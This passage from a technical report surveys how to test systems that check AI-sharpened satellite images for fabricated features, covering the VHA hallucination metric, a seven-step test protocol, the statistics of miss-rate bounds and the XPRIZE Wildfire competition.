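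In a separate test, Li and colleagues tried to map single dead trees, whose crowns are 5 to 10 m wide, smaller than a Sentinel-2 pixel. Maps made from the unsharpened images scored close to zero, and sharpening added at most about four percentage points. The pixel values of the sharpened images were about as accurate as in the other tasks, so checking them would not have revealed the poor mapping results.

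GeoSR-Bench leaves out object detection, change detection and disaster monitoring, where a single fabricated feature would probably do the most harm.

### Asking questions about both images

*VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, October 2026) is a measure that uses a vision-language model to compare a sharpened image with the true one. The model writes short questions and answers about each image, and *VHA* then calculates how well each image supports each answer. The support, s, is the log-probability of the answer given the image minus its log-probability without an image, averaged over the answer's tokens (words or parts of words).

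A question written from the sharpened image can expose an addition. If s is above 0 for that image, the question contributes

max(0, s(sharpened) − s(true) − 0.5)

Suppose the answer is "small shed", with a support of 3 in the sharpened image and −1 in the true one. This answer contributes 3.5, or 0.35 after averaging over ten questions. Questions written from the true image similarly measure lost or altered content, and the final score is the sum of the two averages.

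Ryou and colleagues asked 200 people to rate hallucination in 540 sharpened photographs. The VHA score had a correlation of 0.645 with the ratings, while no conventional measure exceeded 0.299. Computing VHA takes 101 seconds per pair of images, so the researchers also trained a small network, VHA+, to predict the score. VHA+ takes 17 milliseconds and had a correlation of 0.675.

These tests used ordinary photographs, and satellite images would be harder. The instructions call for at most four objects per image, so a town with 200 roofs could contain a false one that no question covers. The questions also come from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that badly undercounted vehicles in aerial images. VHA may also give blurry images better scores, since plain enlargement scored better than all six pretrained generators on both VHA test sets. Because VHA needs the true image, it can help test a system but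 can't check a doubtful building once the system is in use.

### A test protocol

OpenSR-test, GeoSR-Bench and VHA all score images or maps. A test of a verification system has to score its verdicts:

1. Write down the claim, the thresholds and the number of cases, and change none of them afterwards.
2. Hold out whole regions, seasons and sensors.
3. Keep the features as rare as they will be in use.
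4. Score events as well as pixels.
5. Remove one sensor at a time and run the same cases again.
6. Release each image only when it would have arrived, and stop at the deadline.
7. Count undecided cases separately.

Retnanto and colleagues held out two whole districts, but both are in the same city and come from the same sensors. Models can perform much worse on a new kind of data. In *From Sentinel-2 to 1-m Imagery* (2026), a model trained on everyday photographs did only about as well as simple interpolation on real Sentinel-2 scenes. The same paper compares methods on each of 3,015 scenes because an average can hide the scenes where a method fails. A test of a verification system should list its results by scene for the same reason.

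A system's measured precision can change greatly with the base rate. The road detector described at the beginning is right in 15% of its reports when 1% of tiles contain a new road, but it would be right in 95% on a test set where half the tiles do. A tester can add extra tiles with new roads to measure recall, but should calculate precision at the real base rate.

Pixel scores give more weight to large features. Suppose an output contains one real lake of 9,900 pixels and 100 false sheds of one pixel each. By area, 99% of what it shows is real, but only one of the 101 objects exists. OroraTech's event F1 avoids this problem.

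When the tester removes a sensor, some verdicts should change from "confirmed" or "rejected" to "undecided". If the number of rejections rises sharply instead, the software is probably treating a missing image as evidence that the feature isn't there. The tester can look for shared failures by giving two checks the same outdated map and counting how often both are wrong.

A correct verdict that arrives after the deadline should count as undecided, because nobody could have used it. Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 fabricated features, rejects 600, confirms 10 and leaves 390 undecided. Its miss rate is 1.0% across all the features but 1.6% across those it decided. As with the flood maps, the tester has to report the share left undecided next to the miss rate. The tester should also report the same three counts for real features, to show how many the system wrongly rejects.

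### How many cases are enough

Here a miss means that the system confirms a fabricated feature. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system misses nothing in 300 trials, the tester can claim only that its miss rate is at most about 1%, though the true rate may be much lower. To support a claim of at most one miss in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a miss, or considerably more if even one or two misses occur.

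| Misses seen | Upper limit after 300 trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 | 63,000 |

The limit applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If the 300 trials consist of 100 false roads, 100 false sheds and 100 false vehicles, a perfect result rules out only miss rates above about 3% for each kind.

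Like neighbouring calibration pixels, trials from the same scene aren't independent. If m trials come from each scene and their outcomes have a correlation of r, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a verification system makes no errors in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 1%. If those trials are instead patches drawn equally from ten scenes, and results within a scene have a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about 44 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 7%. Adding scenes is usually better than taking more patches from the same ones.

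Natural fabrications are also hard to collect in these numbers. If a network fabricates a building in one patch in 1,000, finding 30,000 examples would take 30 million patches with a reliable reference. At that rate, one patch from each of the 36,000 locations in GeoSR-Bench would yield about 36 fabrications, enough to show only that the miss rate is below about 8%. In practice, a tester could support a claimed miss rate of one in 10,000 only by planting errors, and the claim would then cover only errors like the planted ones.

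### Whether a public test exists

As of December 2026, no public benchmark appears to test a whole chain of checks on fabricated features under a deadline. The closest equivalent is XPRIZE Wildfire, a four-year, $11 million competition. According to XPRIZE's *END DESTRUCTIVE WILDFIRES*, teams in the space-based track have one minute to detect every fire across an area larger than some countries, then ten minutes to report the details with as few false positives as possible. The target fires are 10 m² or smaller, according to XPRIZE. Eight teams from four countries took part in the final tests in New South Wales, Australia, from 8 to 21 April 2026 (XPRIZE, 2026).

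In a separate track for systems on the ground, each system has ten minutes to find and suppress a dangerous fire within 1,000 km² while leaving decoy fires alone. This tests judgement under time pressure, but the decoys are physically present, unlike fabricated features, which exist only in the output.

An agency could build its own test from archived images. It would choose past events with known outcomes, plant false features in some of the AI outputs, and replay everything in order of arrival. The reviewers should not know which cases contain planted features. The agency could then run the system alongside its existing process for a full season without acting on the verdicts. This would also expose the system to cloud, late data and broken links that the replay left out.
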